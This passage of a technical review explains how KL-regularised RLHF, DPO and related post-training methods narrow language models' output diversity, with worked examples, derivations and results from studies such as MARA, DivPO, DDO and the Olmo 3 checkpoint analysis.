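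When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, one value of β makes two answers equally likely. For A and B, this value is 0.1/log(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.196. Above it A is more likely, and below it B is. Both answers remain common only in a narrow range of β, and every other pair of answers has its own range.

### Changing the reward to widen the target

GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the rewards of good but unlikely answers. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), chooses a threshold for a good answer and takes as its anchor z the good answer that the reference model finds most probable. Rewards below the threshold stay the same. Every good answer y gets the new reward

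r(z) + β log(π₀(z)/π₀(y)).

With a threshold of 1 in the three-answer example, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. At β = 0.1, B's reward becomes 1.051, just enough to offset its lower starting probability, so the target gives A and B almost exactly half the probability each. B's true advantage of 0.1 no longer affects the target, because MARA treats all answers above the threshold as equally good.

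Subtracting the usual KL penalty, β log(π/π₀), from MARA's new reward cancels π₀(y) and leaves a constant minus β log π(y). Among good answers, MARA therefore replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus.

In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-3B had to pick 1 or 2 at random and received the same reward for either. With ordinary KL-regularised training, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers. With MARA, many runs produced both about equally often, with no loss of correct formatting.

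In a harder test, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on real chat prompts using a reward model. A second reward model then scored its answers to a separate set of creative prompts. RLOO, like GRPO, is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The last column shows the number of answers that differ in function.

| Training | Test reward | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
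| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA raised quality and the variety of wording, but it restored none of the variety of meaning that reinforcement learning had removed. The increase in distinct answers was less than two standard errors. On two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but broader structural variety did not clearly increase.

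These results are roughly what the target would suggest, because MARA equalises probability across good texts, not across ideas. If one idea has 1,000 good wordings and another has 10, a uniform distribution over good texts gives the first idea 99% of the probability. The bonus is also largest for the texts that are least likely under the reference model, so a strange text that wrongly receives a high reward would gain the most.

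### Training that overshoots the target

In the experiment with 1 and 2, the target cannot explain why some of the collapsed runs ended on 2. Both numbers receive the same reward, so the target keeps the reference model's odds, which favoured 1. Most of the collapsed runs ended on 1, but those that ended on 2 moved away from the target.

Ordinary policy-gradient training can make answers less varied. Suppose each answer has an independent score and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Without a KL penalty, the expected change in an answer's score is proportional to π(y) × (r(y) − average reward), where π(y) is the answer's probability and r(y) is its reward. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers make up the other 0.6. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.4, so the scores of the correct answers rise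 in proportion to 0.18 and 0.06. The common answer's score rises three times as much as the rare one's for the same reward, and its lead grows. If an early batch happens to contain more of the rare answer, a run can shift toward that answer instead. A KL penalty eventually moves the odds between the two back toward those of the reference model, but at β = 0.001 this effect is very weak.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the loss of variety to maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty merely opposes. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, so that common outcomes no longer have an advantage.

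### Models that cannot represent the target

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses rewards of 1 and 0 in more detail. A policy that repeats one correct answer and a policy that gives them all both score 1, so expected reward alone cannot distinguish them. A KL penalty breaks the tie, and as β goes to zero, the target approaches the filtered model, which is the reference model with wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. If A and B are correct and C is wrong, the filtered model is (0.625, 0.375, 0).

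How small β must be depends on how often the reference model is already correct. For a target that is correct 90% of the time, β is 0.23 if the reference model is correct 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is correct half the time.

When the policy cannot represent the filtered model, a small β favours policies that give a few safe answers. One policy scores higher than another on the KL-regularised objective if it is more correct by more than β times its extra KL divergence from the reference model. In an example with five possible answers, one policy is correct 93% of the time and nearly matches the filtered model's proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. Their KL divergences from the reference model are 0.44 and 1.22, so the narrower policy scores higher once β falls below 0.05/0.78 ≈ 0.064. Dymetman argues that a language model can easily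 memorise one correct answer, whereas reproducing the correct proportions requires coordination at every token.

A toy model illustrates the argument. Its answers are sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and an answer is correct if its first and last tokens match, so nine of the 27 sequences are correct. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, without access to the first. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, where each token copies the one before. At β = 0.1, the sequence 000 alone had 97%, and at β = 0.01 it had 99.6%.

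The limits of the policy explain only part of this collapse. Since the last token depends only on the middle one, a fully correct policy can produce at most one sequence for each of the three middle tokens. This accounts for the fall from nine sequences to three. A mixture of 000, 111 and 222 is as correct as 000 alone and, in the right proportions, closer to the reference model, so it scores higher at every β. The further fall from three sequences to one is therefore due to the optimiser's failure to find this better solution.

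Another of Dymetman's experiments supports this reading. When the policy could represent the filtered model exactly, gradient ascent from the reference model still collapsed at small β. Starting instead from the solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse, which suggests that lowering β gradually would help.

Dymetman recommends divergences that stay finite when the target is the filtered model itself, such as forward KL. In the toy model, the best policy under forward KL was much more varied, but it was correct only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the reference model. The example with two city names showed the same trade-off between variety and correctness.

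### Labels that favour familiar text

This kind of overshooting happens when a model trains on its own samples, which DPO does not do. Preference labels also reduce variety, in both RLHF and DPO. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators systematically favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They connect it to established findings in cognitive psychology and report that it appears in preference datasets. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* summarises their evidence that annotators tend to choose the answer to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct.

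A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose that labellers respond to an answer's true reward plus b log π₀(y), where b measures their taste for familiar text. The target becomes proportional to

π₀^(1 + b/β) × exp(true reward/β).

Suppose two answers, A and B, are equally good and have reference probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. With b = 0.5, labellers choose A over B 56% of the time. Without the bias, the target keeps the odds of A over B at 5 to 3, so A gets 62.5% of their combined probability. With the bias and β = 0.1, the exponent on π₀ is 6, so the odds rise to 21 to 1 and A gets 96%.

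This fills the gap in GX-Chen and colleagues' argument about equal rewards. Equally good answers may not have equal rewards once people have labelled them, and the more common answer gets the higher reward. DPO reproduces this bias towards common answers because its optimum follows the preference rates in the labels. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only make the estimate of the bias more precise.

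A small reward difference can also produce the log-probability gap of 14 from the random-choice experiment. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, a difference of 0.14 is enough at β = 0.01. With that difference, labellers would choose the higher-reward answer only 53.5% of the time.

The evidence that this bias causes most collapse is weaker than the evidence that it exists. Labellers may prefer likely text because it is better in ways other than correctness, such as clarity. As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose prompting the model to state a distribution of answers in words. This can show that the model can still produce the alternatives, but that would be true whatever made one answer dominant.

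Some repetition comes from training data and formatting rather than preferences, so changing the preference loss would not fix it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. In *The Price of Format* (2025), Yun, An and colleagues point to the structured templates that mark the turns of a conversation as another cause.

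### How a 60/40 split becomes near-unanimity

Labellers also disagree because they want different things. Suppose that 60% prefer answer X to answer Y. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. In the target distribution, the odds of X over Y are then

(reference odds of X over Y) × 1.5^(1/β).

The table gives the share of X in the target, counting only X and Y:

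| Share of X in the reference model | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 80% | 86% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 27% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% |

The tuned model reproduces the split in people's preferences only if the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β = 1. At β = 0.1, a modest majority preference for one answer becomes almost unanimous in the tuned model's output. At β = 1, a reference model that favors the minority's answer can lead the tuned model to give that answer more often than the majority's.

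*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse. It cites earlier work in which language models often assigned more than 99% probability to the dominant opinion. Xiao, Li and colleagues point out that a perfect reward model would not prevent this, because the distortion comes from the reference model in the penalty. Using another f-divergence does not remove the distortion either, because the penalty still compares the policy with the same reference model.

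They then work out which regulariser would reproduce the labellers' split, with the policy proportional to exp(r). Let the objective be the average of r(y) + R(π(y)), where R is the unknown regulariser. At the optimum, r + R(π) + πR′(π) must be the same for every answer. If π is proportional to exp(r), then r equals log π plus a constant, and the condition becomes

R(π) + πR′(π) = −log π + constant.

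The left side is the derivative of πR(π). Integrating and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The two constants do not affect which policy is best, because each adds the same amount to the objective for every policy. This leaves an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1. In the three-answer example, the best policy is (0.40, 0.45, 0.15), which matches the labellers' preference rates on all three pairs.

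Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus failed badly on real text. The small model OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity of about 2,340, compared with 7 after standard RLHF. (Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step.) Nearly all possible strings are gibberish, and without the reference model, only the reward model keeps the policy from producing them. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy bonus only to answers whose probability under the reference model is above a threshold, and keep the KL penalty for the rest.

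The evaluation samples two answers and compares the policy's relative probabilities for them with the reward model's preference. The average KL divergence between the two fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. However, the average Llama answer grew from 108 tokens to 254, and entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. The entropy figures appear to be per token, in which case the total per answer rose from about 113 to 200. A model can increase a bonus for whole-answer entropy by writing more, so longer answers may explain much of the change.

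The measure is also sensitive to length. Xiao and colleagues found that the reference model usually gives one of two sampled answers nearly all of their combined probability, which they suspect is because the answers differ in length. Like Yang and colleagues' ranking condition, this comparison may be a poor guide to which opinion a model usually expresses.

Matching a distribution over texts does not reproduce the distribution of opinions either. If the majority's view has ten equally good wordings and the minority's has one, a policy proportional to exp(r) produces the majority view 94% of the time, even though each majority wording wins 60% of its comparisons with the minority's. To reproduce the split of opinion, someone has to decide which texts express the same opinion.

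### How far users' average satisfaction can fall

A 60/40 split can arise because 60% of people firmly want X and 40% firmly want Y, or because everyone slightly prefers X but chooses inconsistently. In the second case, giving Y 40% of the time serves nobody. The two cases look the same in unlabelled data with one comparison per person.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much this ambiguity can reduce users' average utility. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and prefers one answer to another with probability σ(s × utility difference), where a larger s means more consistent choices. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations of users.

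Suppose that s = 5 and that 20% of users value X at 1 and Y at 0, while the other 80% value X at 0 and Y at 0.1. The first group chooses X 99% of the time and the second 38% of the time, so X wins 50% of comparisons overall, even though its average utility is 0.20 and Y's is only 0.08. The logistic curve flattens at the ends, so a strong preference changes the win rate by less than its strength would justify.

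With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e⁻ˢ)/(1 − e⁻ˢ),

which is 2.5 at s = 5. Unlimited data do not lower this bound, because the missing information was never in the labels.

RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, can do worse. Without a KL constraint, their distortion grows at least in proportion to s and at most in proportion to s². With one, it can grow exponentially. In an example with s = 10, nearly every user values answer Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0, but one user in 5,000 values Y at 1 and the others at 0. If most comparisons involve Z, the rewards of X and Y depend on how often each beats Z. X wins 0.022% of the time and Y wins 0.025%, because of the few users who prefer Y, so Y gets the higher reward. If the reference model hardly ever writes Z, the KL constraint keeps the policy from moving to Z, and it shifts from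 X to Y. Average utility is then 500 times lower than with X.

The example works only if users are very consistent and most comparisons involve an answer the reference model almost never gives. Data collected from other models could have the second property to some degree. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the reference model itself.

Nash learning from human feedback does achieve the lowest possible distortion. It searches for a policy that no other policy within the same KL limit would beat in a majority of comparisons. Because it does not reduce the preferences to a single reward, a mismatch between the compared answers and the reference model does not skew the result.

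However, a method with low distortion can still give the same answer every time. With two answers, a 60/40 split in users' preferences and no KL limit, Nash learning always gives the majority's answer. Even if every user's utilities were known, a method could maximise average utility by always giving one answer. Reproducing disagreement therefore has to be justified by something other than average satisfaction.

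### When should a model reproduce the split?

Xiao and colleagues want matching only for prompts without a single correct answer, those that depend on opinion or taste. If 60% of labellers recognise the correct answer to a factual question, a policy that matches them is wrong 40% of the time. The sharpening that erases minority opinions helps here. At β = 0.1, a model that starts out equally likely to give the right or wrong answer ends up correct 98% of the time. The same reasoning applies to calculations and drug doses.

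The proportions of different answers matter when someone uses many samples together. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain deciding between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where a 90/10 split and a 20/80 split would lead to different menus. Simulated surveys and random choices also need the right frequencies. A writer who asks for ten story ideas needs variety too, though not necessarily in the proportions labellers would choose.

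However, if users each ask a contested question only once, and opinion is split 60/40, a model that samples views in proportion to their popularity gives 40% of them the minority view and the rest the majority view, without telling either group that opinion is divided or which view is more common. An answer that describes both positions would serve these users better, even if the model gave it every time and scored zero on every measure of diversity.

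## How much variety is lost in practice, and at which stage of training?

A chat model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning before it is trained with any preference loss, and often through reinforcement learning afterwards, so testing only the final model can't show which stage reduced its variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled one model family after every stage. On average, supervised fine-tuning removed more variety than DPO. The size of the reduction depends heavily on how variety is measured.

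### Measures of wording, meaning and modes

The simplest measures, such as distinct-2, divide the number of distinct n-grams (sequences of n tokens) in all the answers to one prompt by the total number. This penalises long answers, because even random text repeats itself more as it grows. In uniform draws from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of distinct tokens is about 99% of the total after 1,000 draws but only 82% after 20,000. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) correct for this. With U distinct n-grams among T in total, and a vocabulary of size V,

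EAD = U / (V × [1 − (1 − 1/V)ᵀ]),

where the denominator is the number of distinct items that T uniform draws would give. Karouzos and colleagues average the score over n from 1 to 5.

Embedding distance measures how much answers differ in meaning. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, and the score is one minus the cosine between two vectors, averaged over all pairs of answers. The Vendi score converts the same cosines into an effective number of modes. For K answers, it is exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of cosines divided by K, and sum to one. Sixteen identical answers score 1 and sixteen unrelated ones score 16. Two unrelated groups of eight identical answers score 2, but fifteen identical answers and one unrelated one score only 1.26. The "modes" need not be real clusters, since sixteen answers that all lie 0.12 apart also score about 1.9. Both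 scores use the same vectors, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

Variety in wording can rise while variety in meaning falls. Sixteen paraphrases of one story, for example, share few word sequences but have similar embeddings. On a set of story prompts, one Olmo line's EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 between the base model and the final one, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. That line's embedding distance fell on all 15 tasks, but its EAD rose on ten. Part of the rise in EAD may have little to do with variety between answers. EAD pools the n-grams from all 16 answers, so a base model that repeats itself within an answer gets a low score even if its answers are about different things.

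Two answers can have very similar embeddings and still disagree, so Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier that detects whether one answer implies or contradicts another. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations about contested values, the same line lost 78% of its embedding distance, but its classifier score fell only from 1.09 to 1.04, where values above 1 mean that contradictions outweigh agreement. The model may still take different sides in similar prose, or it may be incoherent, and these scores cannot distinguish the two.

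### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Olmo 3 is a family of open language models with public checkpoints from every stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues took 13 of these checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, and drew 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6. The 15 tasks included summarisation, mathematics, programming, fiction and contested questions. When a model wrote out its reasoning first, they compared only the final answers.

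The Think line learns to reason before answering. Its supervised stage uses about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models. The model then goes through DPO on about 200,000 pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on checkable rewards with no KL penalty. The Instruct line answers directly. It starts from the Think model's supervised checkpoint and trains on another 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, before its own DPO (about 260,000 pairs) and reinforcement learning. Six RL-Zero models skip the supervised and DPO stages. The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over tasks.

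| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The largest loss of variety in both lines came from supervised fine-tuning, which minimises forward KL from the training data to the model. Forward KL is supposed to make the model cover every mode of the data. It may well have done so here, with variety still falling because data from two related teachers is a narrow target. The Instruct figure supports this reading. The Think supervised run cut variety to 38% of the base model's, and further supervised training on broader data then raised it to 62% for Instruct.

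Karouzos and colleagues attribute DPO's small effect in the Think line to how little variety was left to remove. That can only be part of the explanation, because DPO also removed a smaller share of the remaining variety from the Think model (about 11%) than from the Instruct model (about 37%). The preference pairs also differed, since the Instruct set added multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models.

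Results for individual tasks vary widely around these averages. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 63% of the base model's variety on a code-reasoning task and 53% on one summarisation task, but it increased variety by 21% on GSM8K. On the five tasks closest to ordinary chat and writing (Alpaca, IFEval, WritingPrompts, PRISM and WildBench), supervised fine-tuning removed 55% on average, DPO 8% and reinforcement learning 2%.

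RL-Zero's 93% is less impressive because these models also improved much less than Think and Instruct. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, but preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories 97% of the time. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

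The paper also makes the Think models skip their written-out reasoning, to test whether it narrows the answers, and concludes that variety does not recover on any task. Its per-task figures contradict this for summarisation, where the final model's embedding distance roughly doubled on two of three datasets (0.161 to 0.323 and 0.091 to 0.220), though the summaries were also much worse. Variety stayed about the same on most other tasks, so the general point holds.

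The study shows when variety disappeared, but not how a different loss would have affected it, because no stage was rerun with another objective and the Instruct line was not trained from the base model. The study therefore doesn't test the paper's suggestion that switching to forward KL could raise the final level of variety.

### Wrong answers removed, right answers narrowed

A model that stops making varied mistakes becomes less diverse, and nobody should want that diversity back. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured embedding distance twice, once over all 16 answers and once over the correct ones. Dividing the fall among correct answers by the fall among all answers gives a rough estimate of how much of the loss is real narrowing. For the final Instruct model:

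| Task | All answers: base → Instruct | Correct answers: base → Instruct | Share due to narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
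| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's text gives 38% for MBPP, which appears to be the share due to removing wrong answers. The split is only approximate, because the correct-answer score includes only problems with at least two right answers out of 16, and the base model has fewer of these, probably the easier ones.

Overall variety can also rise while correct answers become more alike. One RL-Zero model trained on code solved about two thirds of HumanEval problems at the first attempt, far more than the base model. Its overall embedding distance rose slightly, to 0.439, but the distance among its correct programs was 0.071, compared with 0.123 for the base model.

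Narrowing matters most when someone draws several answers and combines them. Taking the most frequent of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 56% to 80%, but the Think model gained only 0.4 points, partly because it was already right 93% of the time. The RL-Zero mathematics model and the Think model without its reasoning make a fairer comparison, because both solve about 49% of the algebra problems. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the Think model.

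### Narrowing is common but reversible

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier study of RLHF with PPO. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, RLHF made summaries less varied, both for a single prompt and across prompts, on several measures of wording and meaning, but made no meaningful difference to variety in instruction following. The Olmo results show a similar pattern with DPO. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 39% of the base model's variety on the three summarisation tasks and 10% on the two instruction-following tasks. The task may therefore matter more than the choice between PPO and DPO.

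Neither study had a human standard for how much answers should vary. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* supplies one by dividing a model's collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to a prompt are the same, by the human one. The ratio is above 1 when the model is too narrow and below 1 when it is too varied. For a distribution p, the collision probability is Σ p(y)², and its inverse is an effective number of choices. In the three-answer example, the reference model has a collision probability of 0.38, equivalent to 2.6 equally likely answers, and the target at β = 0.1 has 0.53, equivalent to 1.9.

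The paper applied this to four instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, which answered multiple-choice questions from three large opinion surveys as a member of a given demographic group. Three of the four started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After supervised fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 human answers, all twelve combinations of model and survey had medians within 10% of 1. Fine-tuning on small datasets could move the ratio further from 1, and the model that started closest to the human level rose to 2.2 on one survey before coming back down. In programming, where the comparison was based on code structure, the two Qwen models started out more varied than human programmers and the two Gemma models less varied, and fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

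A theorem in the paper explains why good fitting must eventually fix the problem:

|collision probability of human answers − collision probability of model answers| ≤ √KL(human‖model).

The proof applies Pinsker's inequality to pairs of independent answers. In the three-answer example, if the target at β = 1 stands in for the human distribution and the reference model for the trained model, the bound is √0.055 ≈ 0.23 and the actual gap is 0.07. The bound is weak for long answers, because a KL of 0.01 per token adds up to 1 over 100 tokens, and at that level the bound allows any gap.

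These experiments do not use a preference loss. They show that an instruction-tuned model can regain variety by training on new data with the right variety, at least for short survey answers and programs.

### Choosing different preference pairs

Preference pairs can also be chosen to encourage variety directly. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which keeps the DPO loss but changes which answers go into a pair. The model writes a pool of answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. A threshold ρ defines a good group near the top of the score range and a bad group near the bottom. If scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 25%, answers above 7.5 are good and those below 2.5 are bad. The preferred answer is the most unusual member of the good group, and the rejected answer is the most typical member of the bad group. An answer counts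 as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if its words are rare in the pool, or if another language model judges it to be unusual. At ρ = 0, DivPO picks the best and worst answers, as ordinary DPO pipelines often do.

When asked to invent a person's first name, city of birth and occupation, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Any answer in the right format earned a reward of 1, so DivPO's main pairs ranked rarer valid answers above common ones. Lanchantin and colleagues measured variety as the number of unique attributes divided by the number of valid answers, over 10,000 samples. When training used fresh samples throughout, DivPO's average was up to 30% higher than the starting model's and 45.6% higher than DPO's, and its quality was better than DPO's. They also report a 74.6% increase in story diversity at similar win rates, though one of the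 story tasks requires only five keywords that fit a title.

In this test, DPO made valid answers less varied even though, with equal rewards, its target keeps the starting model's odds between them. The loss of variety therefore came from the training process. DivPO counteracts it by labelling rare answers as better, the reverse of annotators' bias towards familiar text. With a fixed set of pairs, nothing in the loss function stops rare answers from becoming more likely than common ones, whereas online training uses fresh samples to update which answers are rare. This may be one reason why online DivPO reached up to 9% more variety than the offline version.

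### Using ties

Most DPO datasets leave out pairs of about equal quality. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) includes them by replacing the Bradley-Terry model in the loss with one that allows ties. In Rao and Kupper's version, the first answer wins with probability σ(d − α), where d is β × margin and α is a threshold below which a judge notices no difference. The paper sets α = log 3, so that equally good answers tie half the time. At d = 1.1, the first answer has a 50% chance of winning, a 40% chance of tying and a 10% chance of losing. Training on a pair labelled as a tie pulls d towards zero, which moves the odds between the two answers towards those of the reference model.

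Without such pairs, DPO separates equally good answers almost at random. Chen and colleagues trained a translation model on clear preferences at β = 0.1 and tested it on held-out pairs of near-equal quality. The value of d averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2, so the model strongly favored one answer in most of these pairs. Training with ties and the Rao-Kupper loss gave an average of 0.0 and a standard deviation of 1.3. Adding near-equal pairs to ordinary DPO, which still treats one answer in each as the winner, made translations and summaries worse. The tie-aware losses matched the performance of DPO on clear pairs while keeping the model closer to the reference model. Chen and colleagues did not measure diversity, but large random shifts between equally good answers could plausibly reduce it.

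### A target for successful alternatives

*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit target for the odds between good answers. The method, DDO, trains agents, which are models that act in many steps. It takes a successful run, returns to an intermediate point, has a larger model try different actions there, and plays each one out to see whether it succeeds.

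Pairs of one successful and one failed action use the DPO loss unchanged. For two successful actions, the target probabilities are proportional to the reference model's probabilities raised to the power α, usually 0.5. If the reference model gives the two actions 80% and 20%, the target is 67% and 33%. To match this target distribution within a pairwise loss, DPO's label of 1 is replaced with a soft label, σ(βm*), where m* is the change in log-odds from the reference model to the target. Among equally rewarded answers, α = 0.5 gives the same target as Soft Preference Learning at T = 2.

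Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on two puzzle games and a simulated shopping site, giving every method the same data. Coverage is the number of distinct successful strategies divided by the number of attempts. The last column shows average coverage divided by average success rate, to separate variety from skill.

| Method | Success rate | Coverage | Coverage ÷ success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
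| DPO | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| DivPO, word frequency | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| DivPO, model probability | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Ties, Rao-Kupper | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Ties, Davidson | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| DDO | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

DDO has the best success rate and coverage, but the last column suggests it mostly preserved the starting model's variety while solving more tasks. DivPO and the tie-aware losses, which Ko and colleagues had to adapt to this setting, recovered little of what DPO lost. In one game, the training data also affected how much DDO improved on DPO's coverage, with a gain of 0.09 on the branching data but only 0.02 on ordinary runs.

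Raising the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 increased DPO's coverage from 0.31 to 0.39, nearly DDO's level, and lowered its success rate by only one point. Most of the gap in success between DPO and DDO already existed at 0.6, although the paper describes the higher temperature as sacrificing success for coverage. DDO's clearer advantage is therefore its higher success rate. It is unknown whether these results carry over to chat, because the tasks have short actions and an automatic test of success.

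### How much could a better preference loss recover?

If a new loss that removed no variety had replaced DPO in the Olmo pipeline, and every other stage had the same effect as before, most of the decline in variety would remain. The final Instruct model would keep about 57% of the base model's variety instead of 34%, and the Think model would keep 42% instead of 38%. On the five chat and writing tasks, the Instruct model would keep 43% instead of 35%.

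Competition mathematics has more to gain from variety. The embedding distance between the Instruct line's correct algebra answers fell from 0.119 to 0.110 in supervised fine-tuning, then to 0.067 in DPO and 0.057 in reinforcement learning. In geometry, DPO accounted for nearly all of the net fall. Accuracy also dropped during DPO, from 56% to 51% in algebra and from 26% to 23% in geometry, so better accuracy did not offset the loss of variety at that stage.

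These estimates assume that later training would not remove the extra variety, which is doubtful. On GSM8K, DPO increased the Instruct model's variety by 21% of the base level, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%. The estimates also apply only to losses that preserve variety. A method that rewards variety can raise it above its starting level, as DivPO did with invented people, but someone must choose which differences to reward.

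## Does matching the distribution of rewards during reinforcement learning keep more variety?

In online reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and the scores determine the next update. Several recent methods train the policy to produce answers in proportion to exp(reward) instead of maximising average reward, and their papers credit this change with more varied solutions. But KL-regularised reward maximisation already has the optimum π₀ exp(r/β)/Z, so the contrast is weaker than it sounds. When two methods share a target of this form, any difference between the trained models must come from β, from how each method estimates its gradient, or from training on answers from an older version of the policy.

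### Distributional policy gradients

Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman introduced distributional policy gradients (DPG) in 2019, and Khalifa and colleagues applied an adaptive version to pretrained language models in 2021. DPG minimises forward KL to a target q, which requires averaging over answers from the target. Since nobody can sample from the target directly, DPG samples from the policy and reweights:

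gradient of KL(q‖π) = −E[(q(y|x)/π(y|x)) ∇log π(y|x)], with y drawn from π,

where ∇log π is the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more likely. An answer that is twice as likely under the target as under the policy gets a weight of 2. The weight depends on the normalising constant Z, which equals the average of π₀ exp(r/β)/π over answers from the policy, so a batch of samples also gives an estimate of Z.

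Go and colleagues extended the method to every f-divergence. With u = π/q, the gradient of D_f(π‖q) is the average of f′(u) ∇log π over the policy's answers, so each divergence gives an ordinary policy gradient with −f′(u) as the reward. For forward KL, this reward is 1/u. For reverse KL, it is the KL-penalised reward divided by β, plus a constant that includes Z and does not affect the average gradient. For Jensen-Shannon, the reward depends nonlinearly on Z, so an error in Z changes how strongly training pushes one answer relative to another.

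*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) applies this approach to proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Its method, α-DPG, uses a parameter α to move between forward and reverse KL, which trades precision against coverage. Low values of α gave the best coverage of any method compared.

### The trajectory-balance loss

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, take their loss from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to build objects step by step with probability proportional to a reward. The picture is of a quantity Z that enters at the prompt, splits at every token and arrives at each finished answer in the right amount. In the notation used so far, the trajectory-balance loss is

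(log Z(x) + log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) − r(x, y)/β)².

A small network predicts log Z from the prompt. The next two terms together form the policy's log-ratio, and the last is the scaled reward. If the bracket is zero for every answer, the policy equals π₀ exp(r/β)/Z. If the bracket is positive for an answer, that answer is too likely and training lowers its probability.

The gradient is twice the bracketed term times ∇log π. When the answers are sampled from the current policy, ∇log π averages to zero, so log Z drops out and the remaining terms average to twice the gradient of reverse KL. Zhu and colleagues prove this equivalence. They also rewrite the objective as reward plus entropy plus the log-probability under the reference model, and the last two terms together form a KL penalty. FlowRL's basic objective is therefore KL-regularised reward maximisation.

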